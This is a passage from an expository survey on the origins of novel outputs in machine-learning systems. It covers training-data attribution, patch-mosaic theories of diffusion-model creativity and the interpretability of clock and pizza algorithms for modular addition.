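Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found that a model can partly learn a skill without any direct examples of it. They trained chess models on games in which no check ever occurs, then tested them on positions where a player had to respond to check. In 65–68% of games, the legal reply these models ranked highest was the move actually played, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. The models trained without checks must have learned most of what makes a good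 reply from other positions.

But they had not learned the whole skill. In a related experiment, a model read games containing checks, but its training objective ignored its predictions of the replies. It gave 48% of its probability to moves that would be legal only if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for an ordinary model. Marosi and Antal then restored those predictions to the objective. Within a million tokens, less than 1% of what an untrained model needed to learn the skill, a third of the probability moved away from moves that ignored the check. The model's ranking of the legal replies did not change, so it had learned from the examples of check only that it must answer a check, having already learned how to choose among the answers from other positions.

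A control experiment supports this explanation. Marosi and Antal scrambled the replies by a fixed rule, creating a task that was just as hard to learn from scratch but no longer made sense as chess. The partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one, so their earlier training had prepared them for the real rule in particular. A model with 7 billion parameters likewise quickly regained a programming language that the researchers had filtered out of its training text.

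A more direct test of discovery would be to train a model only on text from before a certain date. If the model then produced a method invented after that date, it could not have copied the method from its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model of this kind and checks for leaks by asking it about historical events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that the training data includes later text. The check is imperfect because even a correct answer about an earlier event may come from a modern account that the filter missed.

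Sometimes the cause of a novel method is a property of the whole dataset rather than any particular document. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) studies facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If ten documents each state one fact, and three of those facts appear only once, a standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next document states a new fact is 3 in 10. A model whose probabilities reflect its data should therefore give more probability to unseen statements when more of the facts in its data appear only once.

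Some of the plausible unseen statements a model produces will be true and others false. If one in five is true, the model will produce four falsehoods for every discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the share of one-off facts in training sets for materials science and genomics, and models trained on a larger share made more discoveries. The test answers came from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The share of one-off facts helps explain how readily a model makes discoveries, but not why it made a particular one.

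### Sorting the origins of a system's ideas

A system that searches for new designs can keep a record of what it consulted, which should make its ideas easier to trace. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used language models to propose, program and test network architectures. The system tried 1,773 designs, all descended from an existing architecture called DeltaNet. For each proposal, it received records of five earlier experiments and relevant ideas from published papers.

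The researchers then had a language model sort the components of the designs by their most likely origin.

| Designs | From the literature | From the system's own experiments | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,773 | 51.7% | 38.2% | 10.1% |
| The best 106 | 48.6% | 44.8% | 6.6% |
| The rest | 51.9% | 37.7% | 10.4% |

Liu, Nan and colleagues compare the designs to AlphaGo's move 37, but by their own count about nine tenths of the components came from papers or earlier experiments, and the best designs had the smallest share of original components. The best designs also drew a larger share from experiments, which the researchers take as proof that breakthroughs require a system to learn from its own results. The table can't prove this, because timing alone might produce the pattern. Later designs had better experiments to build on and also tended to score higher.

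The percentages are rough. The paper doesn't report checking the sorting against human judgment, and small errors would greatly change the share of the smallest category. If the sorter mislabeled 5% of the borrowed components as original and made no other mistakes, the true original share would be about 5.4% for all designs and 1.7% for the best ones. The sorter also classified components from written descriptions of the designs. A component's resemblance to a paper doesn't show that the idea came from that paper.

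"Original" also meant only that an idea seemed to come from neither the papers nor the experiments that the system received. The language models making the proposals had been trained on a great deal of text, and an idea reproduced from that text would count as original. The table therefore usefully describes how the system used its inputs, but it is poor evidence of how much the system invented.

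### When the learner makes its own data

The system itself produced the experiments that 38.2% of the components came from, so explaining the origin of those components also requires explaining where the experimental results came from.

In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) trained a language model to write programs for image-recognition networks, starting from 1,698 examples. In each of 22 rounds, the model wrote new programs, and the researchers added some of them to its training data. To be added, a program had to run, reach 40% accuracy after one pass through a set of images, and differ enough from the existing examples. By the end, the model had written 455 of the 2,153 examples, or 21%. The share of its working programs that reached 40% accuracy rose from 2% in the first round to 93% in the last.

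An influence function might correctly trace a program from the last round to one of those 455 examples, but an earlier version of the same model wrote that example. A fuller explanation would also have to include the original examples, the chance involved in writing each program, and the tests used to decide which programs to keep. People chose the 40% threshold, and a different threshold would have produced different data.

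AlphaGo Zero learned from games of self-play, each produced by its network at the time, the rules and the search. Attributing one of its methods to this data leaves the network that played those games to be explained, and then the network before that. The first network had random weights, which contain no knowledge of Go. The explanation therefore has to come from the factors that acted at every step: the rules, the objective, the search, the architecture, the learning rule and chance.

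Self-generated data also complicate removing an example. An influence function estimates the effect of removing one example while the rest of the data stay the same. But if AlphaGo Zero had never learned from a certain early game, its next network would have been slightly different and would have played different games. An investigator can hold the later games fixed, which measures the direct effect of the missing game, or let the system generate new ones, which measures the total effect. The second experiment is more realistic, but chance may affect its result more than the missing game does.

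### What outsiders cannot check

All of these methods require access to the training data, which many developers don't publish. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) notes that even developers who publish their models' weights typically don't disclose the training data, and uses a large public collection of code as a substitute.

A match in a substitute corpus shows that a text existed, but not that the model learned from it. Finding no match is even weaker evidence, because the real corpus may contain private, licensed or machine-written text that the substitute lacks. Outsiders also cannot tell how often a text appeared in training or whether a filter removed it. If a model repeats a long and unusual passage word for word, its training data almost certainly contained that passage, but a method expressed in new words cannot be traced this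 way.

Outsiders often have to rely on studies by people with access to the training data. Ruis and colleagues could rank documents because several of them worked at Cohere, and they published their questions and some of the relevant documents, but not the whole corpus. A company could also let outsiders search its data without releasing it, for example with OLMoTrace, which works for any model whose provider has the full training data. Users would still have to trust that the searchable copy was complete. For OpenAI's unit distance proof, even a complete search could show only whether the training data included the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Finding out whether the model could have produced the proof without that work would require retraining it with the work removed, which only OpenAI could do.

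## How architecture produces images that are not in the data

Access to the training data doesn't always show where an output came from. Diffusion models, which generate images, have a training objective with an exact best solution that can only reproduce training images. The objective therefore opposes new images, in the sense described earlier, yet trained models produce them all the time. For small models, researchers can explain this largely from the architecture and can predict individual new images with a formula.

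### Making an image out of noise

A diffusion model starts from random static and removes noise in small steps until an image remains. It learns to do this from training images that a program has mixed with noise:

noisy image = √*a* · image + √(1 − *a*) · noise.

An image here is a list of pixel values, and the noise is a separate random number for each pixel, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The value of *a* runs from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise. If *a* is 0.64, a pixel with value 0.5 and a noise value of −1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2.

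The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and estimates the noise. The objective is the squared difference between its estimate and the true noise, averaged over many images and noise levels. Several images, each with different noise, could have produced the same noisy image, so the estimate with the lowest error is an average of the possible noise values, weighted by their probability.

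Dividing this average by −√(1 − *a*) gives the score, the direction in which the probability of a noisy image rises fastest. To generate an image, a program draws pure noise and follows the score in small steps while *a* rises from 0 to 1. One common version adds no randomness after the start, so the starting noise determines the final image.

### Why a perfect model could only copy

For a finite set of training images, the score that meets the objective perfectly has an exact formula. For a noisy image *x*, it is

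score(*x*) = Σ W(*y*|*x*) · (√*a* · *y* − *x*) / (1 − *a*),

where the sum runs over every training image *y*. The term √*a* · *y* − *x* points from the noisy image toward a faded copy of *y*. Dividing by 1 − *a* strengthens this pull as the noise decreases. The weight W(*y*|*x*) is the probability that *x* came from *y*:

W(*y*|*x*) = exp(−‖*x* − √*a* · *y*‖² / (2(1 − *a*))) / Z.

Here ‖…‖² is the sum of squared differences over all pixels, and Z is the number that makes the weights add up to 1.

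If two one-pixel training images have values −1 and 1, and the noisy value is 0.3, the weight on the image with value 1 is 70% at *a* = 0.5 and 99.7% at *a* = 0.9. Moving toward a training image also raises that image's weight, which strengthens the pull toward it. By the end, one training image has all the weight, and the output is a copy of it.

Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, checked this numerically for a related kind of model, in which each pixel has one of a few values and noise replaces that value with a random one. When they ran the ideal formula, every final image matched its nearest training image in more than 98.8% of its pixels.

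A diffusion model that makes new images has therefore not reached the optimum of its training objective. That alone does little to explain the images, since most ways of missing the optimum would produce garbage.

### The best score from a small window

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) looks for the explanation in convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network computes a pixel's new value from a small square around it, using the same weights everywhere. This creates two constraints. The output at a pixel depends only on a window around it (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation equivariance).

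Kamb and Ganguli then worked out which function comes closest to the ideal score under both constraints. At pixel *i*, it is

score at *i* = Σ W(*p*|window around *i*) · (√*a* · *p*₀ − *x*ᵢ) / (1 − *a*).

The sum now runs over every window-sized patch *p* from every position in every training image. The center pixel of the patch is *p*₀, and *x*ᵢ is the noisy value at *i*. The weight has the same form as before but compares the patch only with the window around *i*.

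Locality gives each pixel its own set of weights, so distant parts of the picture can move toward different training images. Locality alone would allow such mixtures, but each patch would stay in its original position. Equivariance lets a patch from one corner of a training image end up in the middle of a new one, though without locality it would allow only shifted copies of training images.

Kamb and Ganguli also proved that, if the generation process converges, every pixel in the finished image equals the center pixel of the training patch that most closely matches that pixel's window. They call such an image a locally consistent patch mosaic.

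Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros, and a window that includes some of these zeros reveals how close it is to the edge. For such a window, the formula uses only patches at the same distance from the edge. When Kamb and Ganguli joined opposite edges instead of adding zeros, networks trained on handwritten digits produced images that looked more like texture than like digits, as their formula had predicted.

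### A ring of eight pixels

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. We can work through a smaller version on a ring of eight pixels, where black is −1, white is 1, and each window contains a pixel and its two neighbors. Suppose that at *a* = 0.5 the noisy values around the ring are

0.9, 0.4, 0.7, −0.2, −0.8, −0.5, −0.3, 0.2.

With these training images, the weights depend only on the sum of the values being compared. The ideal formula uses all eight values, which add up to 0.4, and gives the white image a weight of 76%. That weight applies to every pixel, so it pulls even the darkest ones toward white, and the whole ring becomes white.

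The local formula uses a different sum for each pixel. The window around the fifth pixel adds up to −1.5, which gives black a weight of 98.6%. The window around the second adds up to 2.0, which gives white a weight of 99.7%. When the calculation is finished, the first three pixels and the last one are white and the other four are black, though neither training image contains both colors.

An image on this ring is stable when every pixel has the majority color of its window. Each pixel must therefore match at least one neighbor, so each color comes in runs of two or more. Two stable images are solid. Another 40 have one white run and one black run, since the white run can be two to six pixels long and start at any of eight positions. The last four alternate pairs of white and black pixels. Of these 46 stable images, 44 match neither training image. A ring of 16 pixels has 2,206 stable images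 with the same two training images.

Equivariance makes no difference in this example because a solid image has the same patches everywhere. With photographs of faces, equivariance would allow an eye to appear where a chin should be.

### Predicting the output of trained networks

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to a trained network and to their formula, then compared the two images pixel by pixel. They repeated this for 100 starting noises per network and measured the match by r², which is 1 for perfect agreement. The first four rows below are for a ResNet, a plain stack of eight convolutional layers. The last row is for a network with attention layers, which can use the whole image.

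| Training images | Median r², local formula | Median r², ideal formula |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR10, network with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The ideal formula scores well above zero even though it only copies training images, probably because the image it copies has a similar layout of light and dark areas. Kamb and Ganguli also give a lower figure, 0.90, for the ResNets on FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. The best version of the theory scored between 0.89 and 0.93 for U-Nets, which are convolutional networks that also process shrunken versions of the image.

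The theory doesn't determine the window's width, so Kamb and Ganguli had to fit it to each network. On a separate set of runs, they compared the network's noise estimates with the formula's at various widths and kept the width that matched best at each noise level. The fitted windows begin wide and shrink to 3 by 3 pixels in the last few steps.

This fitting is too limited to explain the results. The formula took 20 steps to make an image, so it used at most 20 fitted widths per network, and it used the same widths for every image, while a single CIFAR10 image contains 3,072 pixel values.

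The networks were small, however, and the images were at most 32 pixels wide. The ResNet had about 3.5 million weights in its six middle layers, and its output at any pixel could depend on an area of at most 17 by 17 pixels.

Networks trained on images of clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula made the same mistakes when it started from the same noise. In the late steps the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so one side of the picture can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs are forming elsewhere.

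On faces, the U-Net was not fully equivariant. A version of the formula in which patches keep their original positions matched it better, with an r² of 0.90 against 0.85. Unlike the ResNet, the U-Net can use information from the entire image, including the borders, so its output at a pixel can depend on where that pixel lies. Position is useful for faces because the eyes and mouth are in nearly the same place in every CelebA photograph.

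Someone who knew only the objective and data would have predicted copies of training images in all these cases. Knowing the architecture as well makes it possible to predict particular new images, because the objective still has a single best solution among the functions that meet both constraints. Ganguli told Quanta Magazine that such a close match between predicted and actual images was "unheard of in machine learning".

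### Does locality come from the network or the data?

If the U-Net can draw on the whole image, its architecture doesn't explain why it uses small windows. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training images do. In most photographs, neighboring pixels have similar colors and distant ones are only weakly related, so nearby pixels are the most useful for removing noise.

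One study measured how much each output pixel changed when each input pixel was slightly altered. On CIFAR10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer showed similar patterns of local sensitivity, even though the transformer's attention lets every part of an image influence every other part. On centered faces, the patterns followed features such as the eyes and were not purely local.

In their most direct test, they added a faint letter W to every CIFAR10 image, in a color chosen at random for each image. This made the pixels along the W correlated, however far apart they were. A U-Net trained on the altered images developed a W-shaped pattern of sensitivity, so a convolutional network can learn to use distant pixels when they are correlated in the training data.

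Lukoianov and colleagues then calculated the windows from the data instead of fitting them to a network. They started from the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of input pixels. It breaks an image into patterns and keeps a share *v*/(*v* + *n*) of each, where *v* is the pattern's variance across the training images and *n* is the variance of the noise. If the noise variance is 1, a pattern with variance 4 keeps 80% of its strength, while one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. The filter also shows which input pixels matter to each output pixel, and the new formula compares training images with the noisy image at those pixels only.

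| Method | CIFAR10 | CelebA-HQ (faces) | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter alone | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second network with a different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

These r² values are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Lukoianov and colleagues used a different U-Net, took fewer steps to make each image, and defined r² so that a poor prediction can score below zero. On their test, both formulas leave a good deal unexplained. Chance in training determined which algorithm the sorting transformers learned, but the last row shows that it had little effect on the images here. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, which develops another patch-based theory, notes that even differently built models tend to produce similar images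 when trained on the same data.

In a revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues write that the "primary role" of architectures is "to capture locality patterns inherent in the data". This seems right for the U-Net, but the ResNet's 17-pixel limit comes from its architecture. The ideal formula uses the same data and only copies training images, so correlations in the data can't be the whole explanation. Something must also keep the network from learning that formula.

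Diffusion models produce new images partly because training stops before they memorize the data. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small gray images of faces. They counted an output as memorized if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest. A network with 4 million parameters needed about 100,000 training steps to produce good images, however many faces it learned from. Memorization began after roughly 300 steps per training image. By these figures, a network trained on 1,000 images produces good, new images between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps, and one trained on 8,000 images does so until about 2.4 million steps.

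Bonnaire and colleagues found that memorization begins later for larger datasets even when every training step uses the entire dataset, so that every network has trained on each of its images equally often. This rules out the explanation that small datasets are memorized earlier simply because their images are repeated more often. They suggest that networks learn the smooth, broad features of the score first, and only much later the sharp details that distinguish individual training images. With enough data, a network of fixed size can't represent those details, so it won't memorize however long it trains.

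The explanation must therefore include the learning rule and the length of training as well as the architecture. The same U-Net trained on the same faces can produce new images after 200,000 steps and copies of its training images after several million.

### Attention and larger models

Most leading image generators use attention, so Kamb and Ganguli's r² of 0.77 for a network with attention is most relevant to them. For this test, Kamb and Ganguli left the formula unchanged and reused the window widths from the ResNet. In the largest group of outputs, the network seemed to form a recognizable object from the formula's mosaic, often by sharpening the foreground and smoothing the background. Other outputs were as incoherent as the mosaic, or coherent but unlike it.

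*Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. Its analysis suggests that attention arranges local features consistently across the whole image, and the paper confirms this on a purpose-built dataset. This would explain how a network with attention might avoid errors such as trousers with a third leg.

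Even large models may depend mostly on nearby information. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) replaced each layer of attention across the image in Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, with one limited to a 13-by-13 window, and the model still made coherent, high-quality pictures. Information can travel across the whole image by passing through several such layers, so this doesn't show that the finished pictures are mosaics of small patches.

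For convolutional networks, the theory has also predicted outputs on new tasks. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to networks that sharpen blurred photographs, fill in missing areas or reconstruct medical scans. The resulting formula matched the outputs of three architectures to about 25 decibels or better, a typical error of at most about 6% of the full brightness range. It matched best where the training data contained many similar patches.

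Bechara and colleagues found the same dependence on common patches in models whose pixels have a limited number of values. With eight possible values per pixel and 5,000 training images, the formula and the network agreed on a pixel's most likely value 92% of the time for 3-by-3 windows, but only 82% for 7-by-7 windows. There are about 134 million possible 3-by-3 patches and about 10⁴⁴ possible 7-by-7 patches, while 5,000 CIFAR10 images contain only about 5 million patches of either size. For most large windows, no training patch is a close match, so the network has to predict the pixel in some way the formula doesn't describe.

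Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, studied how distant parts of an image become consistent when each step uses only local information. In the early steps, a pixel's influence spreads like ink in still water, so reaching twice as far takes about four times as long. They confirmed this in small models trained on a simple grid of black and white squares and on handwritten digits.

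No theory yet predicts the individual outputs of a large model with attention. In a conference talk, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Kamb reported that the local theory also fits more powerful models early in their training. In November 2026, Bechara and colleagues listed attention-based models as a next step.

### From new images to new methods

The images in these experiments are new, but as with the sorting transformers, training produced a procedure close to methods people had already invented. Kamb and Ganguli note that it resembles a 1999 program by Alexei Efros and Thomas Leung, which extended a texture by finding patches like the one around each missing pixel. Nguyen and colleagues compare their formula to non-local means, a 2005 denoising method that averages pixels with similar surroundings.

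The networks also can't be carrying out the formula literally, because the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10 contain about 51 million patches, many times the number of weights in the ResNet. A good match between outputs shows what function a network computes, but not how it computes it.

Like the unit distance proof, patch mosaics are combinations in Boden's sense, since they join familiar pieces in an unfamiliar way. It may also be useful to explain other cases as the mosaics were explained, by finding out what the architecture can't compute and then working out the best solution that remains.

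However, a mosaic only has to be consistent within each small window, so it can contain trousers with three legs. A method has to work as a whole. A proof made of plausible steps fails if one of them doesn't follow, and a sorting program made of sensible lines can still put numbers in the wrong order. Patch recombination could produce candidates for a new method, but something else would have to select those that work.

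A diffusion model makes new images by falling short of its objective, but many other systems find new things by pursuing theirs. AlphaGo Zero, for example, found new sequences of moves because they helped it win. It had no human games to take parts from, so its self-play had to produce the parts as well as the combinations. A theory of recombination would therefore leave much of its play unexplained.

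Some tasks for diffusion models also require more than recombining patches. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a one-layer diffusion transformer trained on pictures of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A separate network checks the answers by reading the symbols in the generated pictures. Recombining patches could produce a well-drawn symbol, but the correct symbol depends on both numbers being added. A model that reliably answers sums missing from its training data must therefore have learned some way to add.

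## Reading the algorithm inside the network

Researchers have identified the method that training produced in small networks that learn to add. They use mechanistic interpretability, which means inferring a network's algorithm from its weights and activations (the numbers its units produce). The best-known case is addition modulo a prime number *p*. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 wraps around to 2. The training data contain only sums like this one, yet many networks learn to solve them with sines and cosines.

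### Grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps in 2022, and researchers call them grokking.

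By the time of the jump, the training error had been close to zero for thousands of passes, so it had little effect on the network's weights. Weight decay drove the change by shrinking every weight slightly at each step, which favors solutions that work with small weights. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the networks never grokked.

### The clock algorithm

The researchers found the method by looking for repeating patterns in the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and a list of 113 numbers allows 56 frequencies. Only six of these had an appreciable size in the weights that encode the input numbers, and the later layers used five of the six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

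The method is easiest to follow with *p* = 7 and a single frequency. The network gives each number an angle on a circle, and each unit is 51.4 degrees, a seventh of a turn. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle of the number 2.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so it adds two angles A and B with the school identities

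cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B,

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B.

For 5 and 4, these give −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees. The network then gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7), which is largest when *c* is the correct answer.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 5 + 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

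With 113 possible answers, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one at any single frequency. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the two waves rules it out.

### Testing the explanation by ablation

A pattern in the weights might have nothing to do with how the network gets its answers. To test this, Nanda and colleagues used ablation, which means removing part of a network's calculation and measuring the effect on its performance. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the error. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the error by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

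They also removed the ten directions in the hidden layer's activity that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. The error rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. So the network needed these waves to add, and they were enough.

The same ablations on earlier saved copies of the network show how the method developed. The network memorized its training sums during the first 1,400 passes. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers to the training sums depended more and more on the key frequencies, although its error on unseen sums stayed high. The sudden improvement came only in the next stage, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. The network had therefore built most of its method before tests on unseen sums could detect it.

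This account relies on hindsight, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from a completed mechanism and apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will happen. The survey also describes a theory that treats grokking as a competition between a memorizing solution and a more efficient general one. This theory, however, correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalize loses the ability after further training on too few examples.

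A network can learn the method without the delay. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) fixed the length of a transformer's internal vectors, so only their direction could carry information. Accuracy on training and test sums then rose together from the start, and the network still used waves.

### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm has to multiply one number's cosine by the other's. Attention layers can do this because they multiply what they read from one position by a weight that depends on the inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer without this ability on addition modulo 59. They fixed its attention weights so that the attention layer could only combine the two numbers in equal shares. The transformer still learned to add, by a method they named the pizza algorithm because it works inside the circle instead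 of along its edge.

The network again places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. Modulo 7, the pairs 5 and 4, 6 and 3, and 2 and 0 all add up to 2. Their midpoints lie on one line through the center, at 231.4 degrees for the first two pairs and on the opposite side, at 51.4 degrees, for the third. Doubling either angle and removing any full turn gives 102.9 degrees, the angle of 2.

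The network doubles the angle without multiplying the inputs. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero, and two of them can compute an absolute value. For any angle *t*, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, so absolute values are enough to double the angle approximately.

The final score for each answer is

|cos(π(*a* − *b*)/7)| · cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, and the second is the clock's score. The distance is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 6 and 3, or any other pair that differs by 3. For 5 + 4, the correct answer scores 0.34 higher than the next-best answers. For 6 + 3, the gap is only 0.08, so a small error elsewhere in the network could change the answer.

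Using several frequencies repairs this. At frequency *k*, each number's angle is *k* times as large, and the first factor becomes |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/7)|.

| Difference between the numbers | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Every difference now has at least one frequency with a factor of 0.90. When the network adds the scores from all three, the correct answer to 6 + 3 leads by 1.52. The trained network also relied on combining scores from several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, it answered 32.8% of sums correctly. It reached 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six.

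### What selects the algorithm

The same training data can therefore lead to either algorithm, and the architecture strongly influences which one a network learns. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from 0, where the attention weights are fixed, to 1, where the network sets them freely. Weak attention mostly produced pizzas and strong attention mostly produced clocks, with a sharp change between them. In wider networks the change came at a higher attention strength. The researchers suggest that extra width gives the other layers more power but does little for attention, whose weights remain single numbers.

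The researchers' detailed explanation of clocks and pizzas covers a minority of the networks they trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, and 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left analyzing those methods for later work.

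Chance also affects what a network learns. Zhong and colleagues report that changing the starting weights alone can change the algorithm. Five of Nanda and colleagues' networks, which differed only in their random seeds, all learned the clock algorithm but with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

The frequencies a network uses are a matter of luck because of a symmetry in the task. If we multiply every number by the same nonzero constant modulo a prime, all the correct sums remain correct, but the frequency of every wave changes. Any frequency can be turned into any other this way, so no frequency fits the full set of sums better than another. The network's frequencies therefore depend on its random starting weights and the random choice of training sums. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, trained 151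 networks with different seeds and found that the key frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all the possible values, as we would expect from this symmetry.

### One algorithm or several?

For almost two years, researchers knew which waves entered and left the hidden layer of these networks, but not how the layer transformed them. They had checked that step only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that in pizza networks the hidden layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to that area, and the total gives a wave with twice the original angle. In the network they studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3% to 5%.

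They also found that the scores of a network thought to use the pizza method fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. Most neurons carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. For pairs whose midpoint is close to the center, this wave raises the correct answer's score relative to the others, which makes up for much of the pizza method's weakness on those pairs. An explanation can pass several tests and still miss a part of the method that affects the result.

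McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5.

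A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors, so the exact theorem doesn't help. Each frequency still narrows down the answer by giving high scores to a group of numbers close together on its circle. The groups differ from one frequency to the next, and only the correct answer scores highly at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, saying that the clock and pizza architectures implement the same algorithm through geometrically equivalent representations.

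The disagreement is partly about how much detail belongs in the description of an algorithm. Multiplying two angles and averaging them are different methods if the description includes how a network combines the angles, but the same method if it includes only how several frequencies narrow down the answer. The two sorting algorithms described earlier differ in a more practical way, because only one handles long lists.

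Researchers have had a similar dispute over how networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and carrying out one and then another has the same effect as a single permutation. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn this task through representations, which are matrices (tables of numbers) whose products mirror the combination of permutations. The clock would then be a special case, since a rotation can also be written as a matrix.

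In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues examined networks trained on the same task and instead found circuits based on cosets. A coset is a set of permutations that share some property, such as moving the first object to the fourth place. If one permutation moves the first object to the fourth place, and the next moves whatever is in the fourth place to the second, their combination moves the first object to the second place. A network that combines enough facts like this can identify the whole permutation.

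Researchers may not be able to tell the two methods apart from the scores alone. The simplest matrices for permutations contain only zeros and ones. If a network multiplies these matrices in the way Chughtai and colleagues describe, its score for a possible answer is the number of the five objects that the answer puts in the right place. A coset method could produce the same count. To decide between the methods, researchers have to intervene inside the network, as Stander and colleagues did to test their account. McCracken and colleagues accept that account and conjecture that networks use cosets, or approximate cosets, for all tasks of this type. They have not tested the many cases between modular addition and permutations.

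Yildirim's experiment is some indirect evidence that the tasks really differ. Constraining vectors to a fixed length removed the delay in modular addition, but no network with that constraint learned to generalize on permutations of five objects in the time allowed.

### Changing the learning rule

All of these networks learned by backpropagation, usually with Adam or a similar optimizer, so the learning rule might have caused the waves. In November 2026, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 31 in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They compared Adam with eight other optimizers and tried several ways of assigning credit, the learning signal each neuron receives.

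Four rules produced only memorization. One of them, sign-SGD, uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier method.

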